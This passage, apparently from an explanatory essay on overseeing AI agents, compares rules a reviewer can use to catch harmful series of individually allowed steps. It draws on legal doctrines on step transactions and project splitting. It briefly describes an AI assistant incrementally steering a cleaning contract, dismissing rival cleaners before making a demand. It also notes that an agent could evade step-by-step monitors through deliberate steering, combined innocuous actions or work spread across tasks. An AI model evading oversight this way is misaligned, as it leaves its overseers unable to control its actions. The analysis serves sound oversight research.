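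The last rule met the target mainly by stopping most of the work. Opoku and Banahene define risk as a share of all tasks, including those the rule stopped. The rule accepted only about 14% of tasks, so roughly two in five of the accepted runs failed. The test was severe, since the lookup failed to find the right passage in 91% of the harder tasks, and the agent used simple, repeatable tools instead of a commercial AI model.

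The guarantee weakens by a margin that grows as new runs differ more from the old ones. In a separate audit, the typical estimate of this margin was 0.675, more than eight times the target, so little of the guarantee remained. An agent that learned which steps score well would also produce runs unlike the old ones, so the method suits ordinary mistakes better than deliberate steering. It can also miss dangerous combinations. If reading a file and sending an email each score zero, doing both also scores zero, unless the email's score takes the file into account.

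### When the law treats a series as one act

Courts and lawmakers have long had to decide when to judge several permitted steps together. In US tax law, a taxpayer may owe less by going from A to D through B and C than by going directly. Under the *step transaction doctrine*, courts can ignore the detour. The Tax Adviser's *step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court as saying that they are not "bound by the twisted path taken by the taxpayer". Courts have used three tests:

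- The *end-result test* joins steps that are parts of a single scheme to reach a particular result. Golding Lawyers' *Step Transaction Doctrine Explained* compares each transaction to a cog on a wheel.
- The *interdependence test* joins steps if one would have been fruitless without the others, as Wood LLP puts it.
- The *binding-commitment test* joins steps if whoever took the first already had a duty to take the later ones. Courts seldom apply it, according to The Tax Adviser.

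In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the U.S. Tax Court used the interdependence test to decide part of a case about three parcels of land that the owners sold cheaply to a conservation group. The tax authority argued that the sales depended on one another and that the owners should lose their charitable deductions. The court disagreed because the buyer could have exercised any of the three purchase options separately, depending on how much money Congress provided.

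In the cleaning contract, the end-result test would join the four changes if the assistant had planned them from the start. The interdependence test would join the dismissal of the rival cleaners to the demand that followed, if the dismissal served no other purpose. The binding-commitment test would not join any of the changes, because nobody had promised to make the later proposals. A reviewer would struggle to use the end-result test on an AI agent, because she can seldom tell whether it has a plan.

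Some rules of international law forbid a series of acts that may each be lawful alone. Under Article 15 of the UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state breaches such a rule once its acts together are enough to constitute the wrong. The breach then extends back to the first act in the series. Omissions count too, according to the Commission's commentary. Article 15 doesn't require proof that the state planned the whole series, but some rule must already define the series as wrongful.

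Article 15 goes further than a running limit because it reaches back to the first act. When the veto-holder with a limit of 10 refuses the sixth step, the first five still stand. If she followed Article 15, crossing the limit would reopen all of them. This makes sense because, as Kurady and colleagues observe, when two steps together push a case past a threshold, whichever runs second appears responsible, although the order may be an accident of scheduling.

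European Union law requires an environmental assessment before anyone builds a project likely to have significant effects, and countries must consider the combined effects of projects when deciding which to exempt. Ireland had exempted some types of project below a certain size. In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96), the European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Ireland had gone beyond its discretion, because it had set its thresholds without considering the cumulative effect of several projects and had not prevented developers from avoiding an assessment by splitting one project into several. With a threshold of 50 hectares, for example, five neighbouring peat workings of 40 hectares each would all be exempt, although together they would cover 200 hectares.

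This approach is triggered by the combined effect of the steps, so it can deal with drift among separate developers as well as with one developer who splits a project on purpose. It also suits a reviewer of AI agents, who can more easily find out what a series of steps does than why the agent chose it. She still has to decide which steps belong to the series. If she includes too few, the agent can avoid the limit by spreading its work over several tasks, and if she includes too many, unrelated work will use up the limit.

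### The rules compared

The rules can cover many of one another's gaps. A reviewer could approve a plan at the start, apply a running limit during the work and compare the result with the starting state at the end. This combination works least well when refusing has come to have serious drawbacks and nobody can restore the starting state. The table shows how far each rule protects a veto-holder when one of the five conditions fails.

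| Rule | Her preferences are circular | Her preferences change | She lets small losses through | She judges steps apart | Refusing has become costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last decision against the starting state | Protects | Protects if she keeps to a standard written at the outset | Limits the total loss to one tolerance | Protects if she sees both states whole | Fails unless she can restore the start |
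| Running limit from a fixed baseline | Limits the loss | Protects up to the limit, if she keeps the same measure | Limits the loss | Covers only what the total measures | Fails |
| Approval of the whole plan | Protects | Protects until the plan changes | Limits the total loss to one tolerance | Protects if the plan shows the whole outcome | Protects until work begins |
| Checks on the trajectory | Help only if they limit a total | Protect while the policies stay the same | Cover the losses they record | Cover the combinations in their policies | Help if they stop the agent early enough |
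| Joining related steps into one decision | Protects once she joins them | Fails unless she keeps to her first standard | Limits the total loss to one tolerance | Protects if she joins the right steps | Fails unless she can reverse the earlier steps |
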